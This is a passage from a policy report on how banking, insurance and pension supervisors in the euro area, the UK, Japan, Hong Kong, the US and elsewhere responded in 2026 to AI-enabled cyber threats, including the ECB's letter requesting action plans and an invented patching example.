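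The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, either through the model's normal online interface or with its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, the maximum fine is about six times the maximum total of DORA's daily penalties.

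These powers may not cover a model offered only to organisations outside the EU, because its developer can argue that the model is not on the EU market. Anthropic might have made this argument about Mythos Preview in April, but it became much harder to make in June, when organisations in seven EU countries got access. Offering the model for free would not have exempted it, because the Act also covers free supply in the course of business.

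#### Whether financial supervisors can see the results

The AI Act does not give the ECB a general right to see what the AI Office learns about a model. The AI Office must protect developers' trade secrets, and it can decide that a bank supervisor does not need the details.

A narrow exception lets national authorities that are investigating a high-risk AI system ask the AI Office to obtain information about the underlying model if they cannot get it themselves. In finance, however, the high-risk uses are mainly assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, and they do not include searching a bank's software for flaws. Shelby notes that a provisional agreement in May 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027.

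Officials could still share some of what they know. DORA created an Oversight Forum that regularly discusses technology risks and vulnerabilities, and the ECB, the Commission and ENISA send observers. If the AI Office found that a new model was unusually good at attacking payment software, the Commission could tell the Forum about the general risk without revealing how the model works. This would take little effort and need no new law, but the ECB could not require the Commission to do it.

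### One model, three users

How much a euro area supervisor can find out about a model depends more on who uses it than on what it can do.

| Who uses the model | What the authorities can demand under DORA | What DORA does not give them |
|---|---|---|
| A bank | The bank's contract, search results and exit plan | A right to use the model themselves |
| The bank's cloud provider, if designated as critical | The provider's security reports and records | Power to force it to follow recommendations |
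| Only a criminal | The bank's test results, repair plans and incident reports | Any information from the developer |

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt pays for a model that ranks patches for its payment system. The model probably supports an important function, so the bank needs audit rights, an exit plan and a tested backup method. The supervisor can check for these and order the bank to add any that are missing. If the bank uses the model only once, to search an old program for flaws, it may need much less in the contract, but the supervisor can still ask for the list of findings.

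A bank may not have the model while its cloud provider uses it to search the provider's own systems. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners of Project Glasswing and are all on the EU's list of critical providers. The lead overseer could therefore ask them what flaws they had found with Mythos Preview in the services that banks use, and how many were still unfixed. According to Linklaters, the authorities said in July that they were in contact with the designated providers.

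This may be the best legal route for EU financial authorities to get information about a restricted model. It bypasses the developer, and DORA requires the overseer to share relevant findings with the banks' supervisors. But the answers would describe only the cloud companies' systems, and a smaller supplier that is not on the list would have to answer only what its contracts require.

If a criminal uses the model but the bank does not, the bank has no contract with the developer, and the lead overseer has no authority over the developer. The AI Office may have some authority if the model is on the EU market. It could ask the developer what it knew about the risk, and the Commission could restrict further sales. But like an export control, a restriction would not affect criminals who have already downloaded an open-weight model.

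The supervisor still has all its powers over the bank. It can order the bank to fix the vulnerability the criminal used and to show that its backups work, even if it does not know which model the criminal had.

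## What has the European Central Bank asked of banks?

Between April and December 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) went from asking informal questions about AI and cyberattacks to requesting an action plan from every large euro area bank. It could do this under existing law and without access to a restricted model. By early December it had received the plans and was comparing them, but had not yet published its conclusions.

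### From routine questions to a letter

The ECB began in April by gathering information through its routine dialogue with banks. Each large bank has a Joint Supervisory Team of ECB and national staff, who read the bank's reports, meet its managers and plan inspections. An ECB official leads the team, and the national members know the local law and language. If a French bank has a large Italian subsidiary, for example, the team may include officials from both countries.

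A supervisory team that already meets a bank's head of security can ask within days how long the bank takes to install an urgent patch. But when a hundred teams each ask about a new risk in their own words, the ECB gets answers that are hard to compare.

In May the ECB called banks to a meeting, where it could give them all the same message. That month Elderson also told them publicly not to wait for access to Mythos. In June he warned that technological disruption and geopolitical fragmentation were putting more pressure on financial infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank warns banks to strengthen resilience*. But meetings and speeches give supervisors little to check afterwards, because a bank's managers can agree with the message without changing anything.

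On 7 July, Claudia Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, sent the chief executives of the large banks a letter titled *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, with annexes. The European Systemic Risk Board published its warning about the same models that day.

In *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman called the letter a material escalation of the ECB's expectations. It also noted that the EU's financial authorities had reported relatively few cybersecurity incidents in June, which suggested that banks' systems were working well. So Buch was asking banks to spend money because of what attackers might soon be able to do, before attackers had done much damage.

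### What the letter asks for

Buch wrote that AI creates no entirely new risks but greatly increases the speed and scale of existing ones. She called this a long-term shift that does not depend on any single tool, and she named no model or developer. This kept the letter from dating quickly and meant the ECB did not have to describe a model it could not test.

#### The board and the old findings

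Buch gave banks' boards the main responsibility for responding. They may need to reconsider how much they invest in technology, where they put their staff and how much risk they are willing to accept. The first annex adds that boards should check whether the bank has enough money, people and tools to patch faster and can cope with the number of system changes this would involve.

She also wanted boards to review their risk measures and limits, including for more frequent patching. A board could decide, for example, that no more than five internet-connected systems may have a critical flaw more than three days old. If the number reached six, managers would have to tell the board.

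The ECB also asked banks to fix without delay the weaknesses that supervisors had already found in inspections, in reviews and in its 2024 cyber stress test, which examined how banks would recover from a successful attack. Banks can do this without knowing about the latest AI model, because they already have a list of what is wrong. The annual review that Walker reported in November suggests that few banks had a short list.

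#### Short-term priorities

The letter's main text lists three short-term priorities. Banks should install patches faster and in larger numbers, get better at detecting intruders, including by using AI, and make sure they still manage the risks from their suppliers adequately. They should first protect the systems that outsiders can reach.

The annex lists four short-term areas, compared with three in the main text. The annex makes protecting exposed systems a separate area and groups suppliers with governance, funding and training. A bank that worked only from the main text might therefore leave out its budget and staff training.

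The first step in the annex is for a bank to list its technology, including suppliers' software and free open-source components, so that it knows which exposed systems it has to protect. The bank should then reduce the number of systems that face the internet and monitor the rest, including cloud services and suppliers' connections to its network. It should fix the systems at the edge of its network before those inside, but keep in mind that some attacks start inside.

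Buch expected software makers to find and fix flaws faster, so banks would receive more patches and need enough staff to install them. Banks should have a way to make emergency changes without destabilising their systems, and their contracts with suppliers should allow such changes. Banks may use AI to look for flaws if they first assess the benefits and risks and keep people in charge.

Like DORA, the letter does not say how many days a bank may take to install a patch. Any single number would be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others.

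#### Longer-term measures

For the longer term, the annex advises banks to assume that attackers will get past their outer defences, perhaps through a zero-day. A bank should divide its network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others, and keep checking the identity of users, devices and programs after they have logged in. These measures address the ability that UK AISI tested in its simulated networks. Banks should also replace outdated technology or, where they can't, surround it with other protection.

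The second longer-term area is recovery. The ECB has asked banks to test their backups and rehearse their response to four scenarios: many fast attacks at once, a widespread break-in through unknown flaws, an attack that destroys data, and the loss of a cloud service. It has also asked them to share information about vulnerabilities and fixes through channels they already trust.

The annex ends with a suggestion that banks consider whether the changing risks should affect which risks they accept, including in their lending rules. For instance, a bank might ask a manufacturer about its backups before lending it €20 million, because a long shutdown after a cyberattack could leave the manufacturer unable to repay.

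#### How binding it is

Under the annex, the action plan should give information on all six areas, but the individual measures are only "for consideration". A bank can therefore divide its network less finely than the annex suggests if it can explain how it will contain an intruder instead, but leaving recovery out of the plan would not meet the ECB's request.

The letter sets out only a supervisory expectation, although A&O Shearman treats the plan itself as a requirement. A bank would still gain little by refusing, since its supervisory team could use DORA to demand most of the same information.

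The second annex refers banks to 13 publications for technical advice. Five are British, two come from EU bodies, and others come from Australia, Canada and Singapore. None is by an AI developer. So a supervisor without access to the models could give banks a good deal of technical guidance by collecting what others had published.

### What banks had to send, and what could wait

Banks had to send their Joint Supervisory Teams an action plan with concrete measures, the resources for them, the people responsible and a timetable.

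Banks had 116 days, until 31 October, to write the plan, but the deadline did not cover the repairs themselves. A bank could have met the deadline with a plan that left its worst system exposed until 2028, so security depends more on the repair dates in the plan than on when the bank submitted it.

Buch postponed the ECB's annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to free staff for this work. She was also willing to adjust inspections and other reviews case by case. A bank might get more time to act on earlier recommendations that had little to do with the letter's priorities but needed the same technology-risk staff.

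Every bank gets the same questionnaire, so the postponement meant that the ECB had to start reading the plans without a new set of comparable answers. But it can use the February answers to check the plans. If a bank wrote in October that it had a complete list of its systems and answers in February that it does not, its supervisors will know to ask about the discrepancy.

The letter went only to the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. A&O Shearman expected national authorities, including Germany's BaFin, to make similar requests of smaller banks. In the mildest of the Systemic Risk Board's scenarios, criminals attack small banks first, so a long delay by national authorities would leave out some of the most likely targets.

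### One entry in an action plan

Suppose a large bank has a remote access gateway through which 3,000 employees and 14 suppliers connect to its network. Anyone on the internet can try to log in to it, so it is one of the systems the ECB wants banks to protect first. The table shows the bank's original entry and the version it wrote after its supervisory team questioned the original. The bank and all the figures are invented.

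| | Sent on 31 October | Revised in December |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Remote access gateway | Remote access gateway and its 14 supplier connections |
| Weakness | Critical patches take 21 days on average | Patches wait for a Sunday, and some wait for one supplier's approval |
| Action | Hire two engineers | Allow weekday patching, and disconnect the supplier if it has not approved a patch within a day |
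| Owner | IT department | Head of infrastructure |
| Deadline | 30 June 2027 | From 31 January 2027, two days for each critical patch |
| Evidence | A new patching policy | Installation records, checked by internal audit, and a surprise drill |

The original entry names a real weakness, and the bank is willing to pay for two more engineers. But when the team asks for the dates of all 12 critical patches from the past year, it finds that the average combines two different problems. Nine patches took 9 days each, and the other three took 57 days each.

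Three patches were slow because the bank had to wait for approval from a supplier that monitors its cash machines through the gateway. The bank had agreed to install nothing without that approval after an earlier patch broke the supplier's connection. The other nine patches were slow because the bank took the gateway offline only on Sunday nights. Two more engineers would not have shortened either delay.

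The team then asks who can decide to shut the gateway at short notice. Nobody in the IT department can, because a committee that meets every two weeks has to agree. The bank gives the decision to its head of infrastructure, who must also explain any delay.

When the head of infrastructure shuts the gateway, people working from home lose their connection for an hour. If she disconnects the supplier, nobody monitors the cash machines from outside until the supplier approves the patch. The board has to accept these interruptions in advance, or she will probably hesitate when she needs to act.

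The team also rejects a new policy as evidence, because it would show only what the bank intends to do. Installation records show what the bank did, but at first there will be too few to prove much. A bank that gets 12 critical patches a year will have only about three to show by the end of April. The team therefore wants a drill in which the bank receives a harmless test patch without warning and has to install it within two days.

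So far, the officials have not needed to know anything about Mythos, but its abilities matter when they decide whether two days is fast enough. If a model can turn a patch into an attack in hours, as Elderson warned, the gateway will be exposed for most of those two days. The officials cannot measure that risk, but they can ask what the bank will do in the meantime. The bank might switch off the faulty function, or let only employees connect until it installs the patch.

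### If the plan is inadequate

A supervisory team would normally start by asking questions like these and requesting a better entry. The ECB's letter provides for this, since each team is to discuss the plan with its bank and then monitor progress.

Suppose the invented bank agrees to the new entry, but its records in May show that the latest three patches took 2, 3 and 19 days. The team asks why one took 19 days, and the bank says the supplier threatened to sue if the bank disconnected it. The team could then examine this one problem by reading the contract and interviewing the people involved. PwC Legal lists such targeted follow-ups among the ECB's tools for checking banks' compliance with DORA in 2026, along with penetration tests and reviews of how banks make changes to their systems.

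The next step could be an on-site inspection. Inspectors work at the bank for several weeks, read its records and test whether its controls operate as its managers describe. They can also find things the plan leaves out. In this case, they might discover a second gateway that the bank acquired when it took over a competitor six years ago but never added to its list of systems, which discussions about the first gateway would not have revealed.

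If the bank still does not act, the ECB can adopt a binding decision after giving the bank a chance to comment. The 2013 EU regulation that made the ECB a banking supervisor lets it order a bank to strengthen its controls, limit its business, reduce the risks in its systems or hold more capital. The ECB might set a deadline for closing the second gateway and forbid the bank to connect new suppliers until it has fixed the first. It could also require more capital, which would make delay more expensive but would not close either gateway.

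In its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers in November, the ECB writes that it escalates its measures when it has findings, so that banks fix them in time. But the passage is mainly about credit risk, and the ECB has not said how many action plans might lead to such measures.

An inspection, a report and a binding decision can together take most of a year, and attackers could use the gateway throughout. The team's questions in November have no legal force of their own, but they could do more for the bank's security than an order the following autumn. The questions work better if the bank knows that an order may follow.

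### The review and the priorities for 2027–29

The ECB told the finance ministers on 9 November that it was assessing the plans to find areas for improvement and would share good practices with the industry. It also reported that more than 90% of the banks it supervises use AI tools and that 85% use generative AI. Nearly all the plans therefore come from banks that need to protect their own use of AI as well as defend against attackers who use it.

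Each supervisory team discusses its bank's plan with the bank, and the ECB is also comparing all the plans, as Buch announced in July. This can reveal problems that a single team would miss. A bank that promises to patch its most exposed systems within ten days may seem quick to its supervisory team, but not if most other banks promise three. If thirty plans depend on the same supplier to deliver patches faster, someone should ask whether the supplier can do this for thirty banks at once.

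On 19 November, the ECB announced its two priorities for the next three years. One is financial resilience to geopolitical and economic shocks, and the other is operational resilience and robust technology. The ECB's *Priorities & risks* says that banks should strengthen their defences against technology-driven risks, and that the ECB will ask banks with unresolved material shortcomings to step up their efforts to fix them. The ECB also wants banks to correct weaknesses in how they collect and report risk data.

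Operational resilience was already one of the ECB's two priorities for 2026–28 before the Mythos announcement. Each Joint Supervisory Team uses the priorities to plan its work on its bank, and they influence the following year's review of every bank. The ECB revises them annually and can change them sooner if the risks change. It may well have to, given how much AI models improved in 2026 alone.

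The ECB also kept its capital requirements for 2027 broadly stable, according to the title of its press release (2026). Banks had come through the year with robust capital and enough cash despite the wars in Ukraine and Iran, according to trend.at's *EZB* (2026). But good financial results are weak evidence that a bank's action plan is adequate.

According to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*, Buch said in Paris on 7 December that the review was still under way. She again promised to share the findings and argued that pooling information makes banks collectively more resilient. She said authorities need common definitions to exchange data. Such definitions would matter for the invented bank's patching times, for example, because one bank may count from the day a vendor publishes a patch and another from the day its own staff finish testing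 it.

The feedback will help banks most if it is specific. They already know they should patch faster. They would learn more from hearing, for example, that the fastest banks let one named manager take a system offline, or that supplier approvals caused most of the long delays. The ECB can publish such findings without naming a bank or revealing an unpatched flaw. It has not given a date for doing so, and the banks that sent weak plans in October may be waiting to learn what a good plan looks like.

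## How have other banking supervisors responded?

Other banking supervisors gave much the same advice as the ECB but mostly put less pressure on banks to follow it. They published statements, wrote to banks or set up working groups with them, usually without a deadline. Canepa's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* reports that, on the day of the ECB's letter, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England called its warning sensible but said of his own approach, "It's not about issuing edicts". He wanted banks and authorities to share what they knew about vulnerabilities.

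### Statements and reviews

The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury wrote in a joint statement on 15 May that the latest models could already do more than a skilled human, faster and more cheaply. The three institutions wanted firms to act in five areas.

On governance, boards should understand the risk well enough to direct the firm's response, spend more where the threat requires it, and consider whether the firm has suitable insurance. Old systems that their makers no longer support deserve particular attention. Firms should also be able to fix more vulnerabilities, faster, and know which outside software their networks contain, including open-source components. They should limit what an attacker could reach, consider using AI in their defences, and be able to recover quickly from an attack.

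The statement ends with a note that it is not intended to introduce new expectations. But an existing rule can require more of a firm when the threat changes. For example, a bank that takes twelve days to install an urgent patch might have met a requirement for adequate controls in 2025 but not a year later. *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker McKenzie, likewise tells financial firms to expect supervisors to judge their controls against a more serious threat. It recommends that they record why they do or do not use AI in their defences.

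The FCA then asked firms how they were using, testing and preparing for these models. In September it published their answers in *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, mainly to help small and medium-sized firms learn from others.

Firms reported that they could now find flaws faster than they could deal with them. Experts dismissed many of the models' findings, but the real flaws still put pressure on the staff who had to fix them. If a model flagged 2,000 possible flaws and each took half an hour to check, a team of five would need five full working weeks to check them all. If 80% of the findings were wrong, the team would still have 400 flaws to fix.

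Several firms also said that models could combine low-severity flaws into an attack, so they had started to rank flaws by the disruption an attack could cause and relied less on individual severity ratings. This evidence from firms' own systems supports Elderson's concern about minor flaws.

The FCA's most important finding for banks without access is that firms thought a model's value depended less on the model than on the tools, controls and people around it. If so, a bank with a public model and a well-organised security team could do better than a disorganised bank with Mythos. But the FCA did not say how many firms it had spoken to, and it relied on what they reported. A firm that has used only one model also cannot tell what a stronger one would have found, and the differences between models on ExploitGym were large. Both the firms' view and the ExploitGym results may be right, since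 a better model does not help a bank that cannot fix the flaws it already knows about.

The FCA added questions for firms to consider, such as where repairs would get stuck, whether they could tell a theoretical flaw from one an attacker could use, and whether they had asked their main suppliers how those suppliers would cope with more patches. Firms did not have to send in answers, but Linklaters thinks supervisors are likely to ask these questions.

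### Circulars and formal requests

Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) moved faster than the ECB and gave more practical instructions. On 24 April the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the country's three largest banks and a representative of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, among others (FSA, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). A working group then drew up nine measures, which the FSA sent to financial firms on 22 May. Crisanto and colleagues describe this as a joint request by the FSA and the Bank of Japan, which took part in the working group.

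The FSA's *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026) gives banks about one month to act, as a general guideline. It accepts that banks cannot hire many more technology staff in that time, so it recommends that they start with their most important services, such as internet banking. It recommends closing unnecessary connections, removing unneeded administrator accounts and installing overdue patches. It also recommends checking that supplier contracts cover patching at night and on holidays, and that suppliers could still do the work if many banks needed it at once.

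The FSA suggested that banks test some patches less thoroughly, and was unusually open about the downside, warning top executives that this could cause more system failures. It also asked banks to decide in advance when they would shut down an important service because an attack seemed likely. A British bank that followed this advice could exceed its own impact tolerance. For example, if it had promised to restore card payments within four hours, a six-hour precautionary shutdown would break that promise even if no attack had taken place.

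The request cites UK AISI's April evaluation, which did not establish whether the strongest models could break into well-defended systems. The FSA concluded that basic security remained essential. AISI's December results reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it.

The request does not mention lack of access, although Katayama discussed it the same day. According to another FSA transcript, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told her that Japan's government and financial sector would get access to the model within about two weeks. The Japanese authorities therefore sought access through diplomacy while telling banks to start work without it.

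The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, wrote to all their chief executives on 2 June. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (HKMA, 2026) asked banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks would become faster and larger, and to check that they and the suppliers they would need could recover from a successful attack. The letter set no deadline and did not require banks to send anything back.

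The HKMA's most concrete request concerns backups. It had already recommended that banks keep a secure third copy of their data for use after a destructive attack. It now asks banks that have one to look for ways to improve it, and banks that decided against it to reconsider. An examiner can check whether a bank has a third copy much more easily than they can check a general promise to be vigilant.

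Hong Kong's securities regulator sent brokers and crypto trading platforms a similar circular on the same day, according to Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). South Africa's central bank had written to its financial sector earlier, on 24 April. Crisanto and colleagues report that the bank stressed continuous monitoring and the role of boards.

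### Working groups with banks

A supervisor can learn things from a working group that it has no legal power to demand, depending on who takes part. Japan's group had 36 members, including banks, the Bank of Japan and the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to teiss' *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*. The security chief of Mizuho, one of Japan's three largest banks, chaired it. Officials could question both developers directly, though the developers could decline to answer.

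In its June letter, the HKMA announced a task force of financial authorities, banks, government departments and cyber experts. One of the task force's main aims is to address "potential information asymmetry" caused by rapid developments across borders, meaning that people in some countries may know more about the new models than people in Hong Kong. The HKMA promised to share the main findings with the whole industry.

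Singapore's task force began bringing its members together in May, but its founders, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the country's banking association, did not announce it until 28 July. Their joint release lists the other members as the three big local banks, the stock exchange and two payment companies, with no AI developer among them (MAS and ABS, 2026). The group plans to share experience, test AI tools for defence and write guidance. The tests could be especially useful to banks without access to a restricted model, because they would show what the available tools can do at similar banks.

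Britain already had such a group. The Bank of England and UK Finance, an industry association, jointly chair the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), whose members include banks, insurers and the companies that run financial markets. Its AI taskforce held a webinar in May and published voluntary guidance in June. According to the guidance, the time for fixing flaws is expected to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours. The authorities were less specific in their own statement of 15 May, where they asked firms to fix flaws "more quickly".

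A working group cannot force a bank to fix security flaws. A bank also keeps unfixed flaws from its competitors, and it may not want to describe them in front of a supervisor who could penalise it. Small banks can rarely spare someone to attend, so they depend on what the group publishes.

### Short inspections

Mark Branson, president of Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, said on 12 May that a new division would make targeted "IT spotlight" inspections. He said these take far less time than full reviews, so BaFin could complete more of them and respond better to recent incidents (The Star, *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks*, 2026).

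Short visits suit a supervisor with many small banks and a threat that changes every few months, because the same staff could complete many more of them than full reviews. As a hypothetical example, if BaFin had 20 inspectors, each available for 40 weeks a year, they could complete 16 full reviews a year if each took five inspectors ten weeks. They could complete 200 spotlight visits if each took two inspectors two weeks.

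On a short visit, inspectors can check whether a bank installed last month's critical patches or can restore a backup, but they are less likely to find a forgotten gateway or a dangerous combination of minor flaws. The visits still give BaFin evidence that a circular cannot, because inspectors see a bank's systems and records for themselves. They also help cover the smaller German banks, which did not receive the ECB's letter.

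BaFin reorganised its divisions from 1 July. In *BaFin strengthens anti-financial crime and cyber supervision*, A&O Shearman anticipates more frequent and more focused audits as a result, and higher expectations for firms' governance and reporting.

### The United States

American supervisors were in a different position because several of the largest banks they oversee had Mythos Preview by the spring. In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the largest banks together to discuss what the model meant for cybersecurity. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described the meeting in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), a speech later that month, and called such discussions extremely beneficial.

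She also said that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to Mythos. A small bank in Ohio, much like the savings bank in Porto, depended on other people's searches.

#### Why federal supervisors preferred flexibility

Bowman argued that AI was changing too fast for rigid guidance. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, June 2026) likewise noted that regulators considered definitive guidance impractical while AI was changing so fast, but warned banks that they still had to deal with the risks.

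Bowman's second reason was that, in her view, supervisors had gradually applied old guidance to things it was never meant for. The guidance covers how American banks should check the mathematical models they use, for example to estimate losses on loans. On 17 April three federal supervisors made clear that the guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. They were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

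She was also worried about small banks, which have fewer resources but still need new technology. Guidance designed for very large banks could stop small banks from adopting AI tools, including tools for defence. More generally, the Federal Reserve was shifting its supervision towards the problems most likely to make a bank fail.

The speed of AI development is a good reason not to issue guidance about a particular model, but a weaker reason not to ask banks to patch faster and test their backups. The ECB named no model in its letter, and its main requests were as relevant in December as in July. Concentrating on financial risk also has a drawback, because a cyber weakness causes a bank no financial loss until somebody exploits it.

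In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked federal supervisors to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally, Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports. Depending on how those policies are applied, an examiner who finds that a bank patches its software too slowly might be able to do little more than mention it.

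Much of the federal debate is about banks' own use of AI. Bowman's July call for "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" referred to banks' lower-risk uses of AI. Canepa contrasted her remark with the ECB's letter, which came out the same day, but the two were partly about different subjects. A supervisor could relax its checks on a bank's chatbot and still be strict about patching. In June, Bowman told Congress that the new models had dramatically accelerated the discovery of vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, including banks.

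#### New York's guidance and the federal clearing house

New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers licensed in the state, published guidance on 21 May. It lists measures for firms to consider in a "heightened" threat environment, such as reducing the number of systems attackers can reach, detecting threats better and preparing to recover. Crisanto and colleagues explain that the release of a model that materially changes cyber risk can count as such an environment. The department can therefore point to the same guidance when another such model comes out.

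The federal government's most practical measure was a June executive order that established Gold Eagle, a clearing house to coordinate how companies find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The order also gives eligible operators, including banks, more access to the government's cybersecurity tools.

A clearing house could help the forty banks that share a payment-message program. If each bank searched the program with an AI model, its maker might receive forty reports of the same flaw, along with many false alarms. The clearing house could check the reports, send the maker a single confirmed one and help plan the release of the patch. It could also organise a joint search that no single bank would pay for. But it would hold a list of unpatched flaws in important software, which would be valuable to an attacker.

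#### Whether this still held in December

The preference for flexibility lasted into December, although federal supervisors had begun to ask banks more questions. On 29 September Bowman said that boards and managers should actively work to prevent cyber incidents, but that supervision should depend on a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Two weeks later, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI. They asked whether banks used Chinese technology, had AI agents in their cyber defences, and could control increasingly autonomous systems.

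On 4 November the OCC, which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The term in the title means AI in general, as it does in a recent executive order. The framework's sixteen parts include cybersecurity, operational resilience and suppliers. The OCC tells examiners to consider how much harm an AI system could do, rather than how advanced it is. For example, it notes that a simple program allowed to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts (OCC, 2026).

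The framework partly fills the gap that the April change left, since it is aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. But it covers how banks use AI and creates no expectations for them, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. The OCC still has not given national banks anything comparable to the ECB's request for a plan.

State authorities were also becoming more active. State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks, mostly small ones. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk levels that examiners may use to inspect banks' AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. They wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies,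 which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

### How far supervisors agree

Crisanto and colleagues compared responses in eleven jurisdictions, counting the EU separately from Germany and Spain. They concluded in September that authorities were converging on keeping their existing rules and having firms carry them out faster.

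British, Japanese, Hong Kong and euro area authorities have given banks similar advice. They all want top management to take charge and banks to speed up repairs, check their suppliers and prepare for attacks that succeed. They also started from similar international standards. Since 2021, for instance, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervisors, has expected banks to identify their critical operations and map what those operations depend on.

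But governance, protection and recovery are such broad headings that most cyber guidance from the past decade would fit under them. Two supervisors could agree on all three and still treat the same bank differently.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore may be an exception to the finding that authorities are not writing new rules. In June it proposed changes to 11 of its notices on technology risk, which would require firms to take measures such as listing their technology, monitoring risks and managing incidents, according to WongPartnership's *MAS consultation on proposed amendments to Notices on Technology Risk Management* (2026). The stated purpose of the changes is to strengthen technology resilience in general, so they may have little to do with Mythos. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, described AI-enabled cyber risk in a parliamentary answer as an amplification of an existing risk.

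The differences are clearer in what authorities asked banks to do by when, and what proof they wanted.

| Authority and document | Deadline | What banks had to send | Which banks | Lack of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, July letter | 31 October | An action plan | Large banks | Elderson addressed it separately |
| UK authorities, May statement | None | Nothing | All regulated firms | Not mentioned |
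| FSA, May request | About a month, as a guideline | Nothing | All firms that received the request | The minister addressed it separately |
| HKMA, June letter | None | Nothing | All banks | Only as "information asymmetry" |
| Bowman, April speech | None | Nothing | Banks of all sizes, with flexibility | Mentioned as a concern of banks |

#### Deadlines and evidence

The Japanese FSA's one-month period ended about two weeks before the ECB sent its letter. The FSA asked for quick action but not for proof, while the ECB gave banks almost four months to produce a document it can check. Suppose an international bank takes 21 days to install critical patches in each of its subsidiaries. Its Tokyo subsidiary should have started to fix this delay by late June, but the FSA may not know whether it did. Its Frankfurt subsidiary could wait until the end of October to explain its plans, and the ECB can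 then hold it to them. In London and Hong Kong, the supervisor would find out by asking or inspecting.

Published documents do not show everything supervisors do. Anand and colleagues reported in October that the Bank of England, like the ECB, was pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. It might therefore have given a British bank a deadline in a private meeting without mentioning it in any public statement. Bailey's approach probably differs less from the ECB's in practice than it appeared to in July.

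#### Small banks

Almost all authorities say their demands should be proportionate to a bank's size. For American federal supervisors, this mainly means asking less of small banks. The FCA tried to help smaller firms by publishing what others had learned, and the HKMA sent every bank the same letter.

It makes sense to ask small banks for less paperwork, since a bank with 60 employees doesn't need sixteen categories of AI controls, but it makes less sense to ask less of them on patching. An attacker with an AI model can try thousands of banks with little effort, and a small bank that takes three weeks to fix an internet-facing system is exposed for as long as a large bank that takes three weeks. Small banks also often rely on a few shared technology suppliers, so a supervisor could help many of them at once by making sure those suppliers patch quickly.

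#### Whether access matters

The British statement and the Japanese request apply equally to banks with and without access to a restricted model. This kept them short and prevented them from becoming outdated when access changed in June. Australia's supervisor was more explicit about how access affects firms, warning of "sovereign access risk".

But neither document covers what a bank without the model should do differently from a bank that has it, though the banks in Ohio and Porto could both have used that advice. A bank without the model might need to isolate its old in-house programs more strictly because it cannot search them as thoroughly, or ask its suppliers whether they have used the model on the software it buys.

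## How are insurers and pension funds supervised against this risk?

Supervisors of insurers and pension funds have mostly given the same advice as banking supervisors. But a pension fund may run almost entirely on other companies' computers, and an insurer may have to pay for attacks on hundreds of its customers in the same week. Australia's APRA and Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) each supervise banks, insurers and pension funds. APRA sent its warning about the strongest models to all three, while OSFI seems to have written only to banks and insurers.

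### What a pension fund has to protect

A pension fund can collect contributions, invest them and pay benefits with very few staff. An administrator, often an outside company, keeps the members' records and calculates their monthly pensions. A custodian, usually a large bank, holds the investments. The trustees who run the fund may own little more than a few laptops, so they cannot install most of the software patches that protect their members.

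The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) points out that British pension trustees remain legally accountable for a scheme's decisions and outcomes even when they delegate tasks to an administrator. The consultancy Segal (2026) suggests that those in charge of a pension plan ask whether anyone has reviewed how its suppliers manage cyber risk, how the plan would detect an incident, and how it would recover.

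The timing of an outage also matters more for a pension fund than for a bank, whose customers use their cards all day. Suppose a fund pays pensioners on the first of each month and its administrator needs three days to calculate the payments. If ransomware stops the administrator for ten days from the 4th, pensioners may notice nothing. If a two-day outage begins on the 29th, the fund may pay late, and some pensioners may be unable to pay their rent. Under a limit set only in hours of disruption, the first outage would count as five times as bad as the second.

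Data theft harms a pension fund's members whenever it happens, because the fund holds their birth dates and bank details. Some of these members left the employer decades ago and may not remember that the fund has their data.

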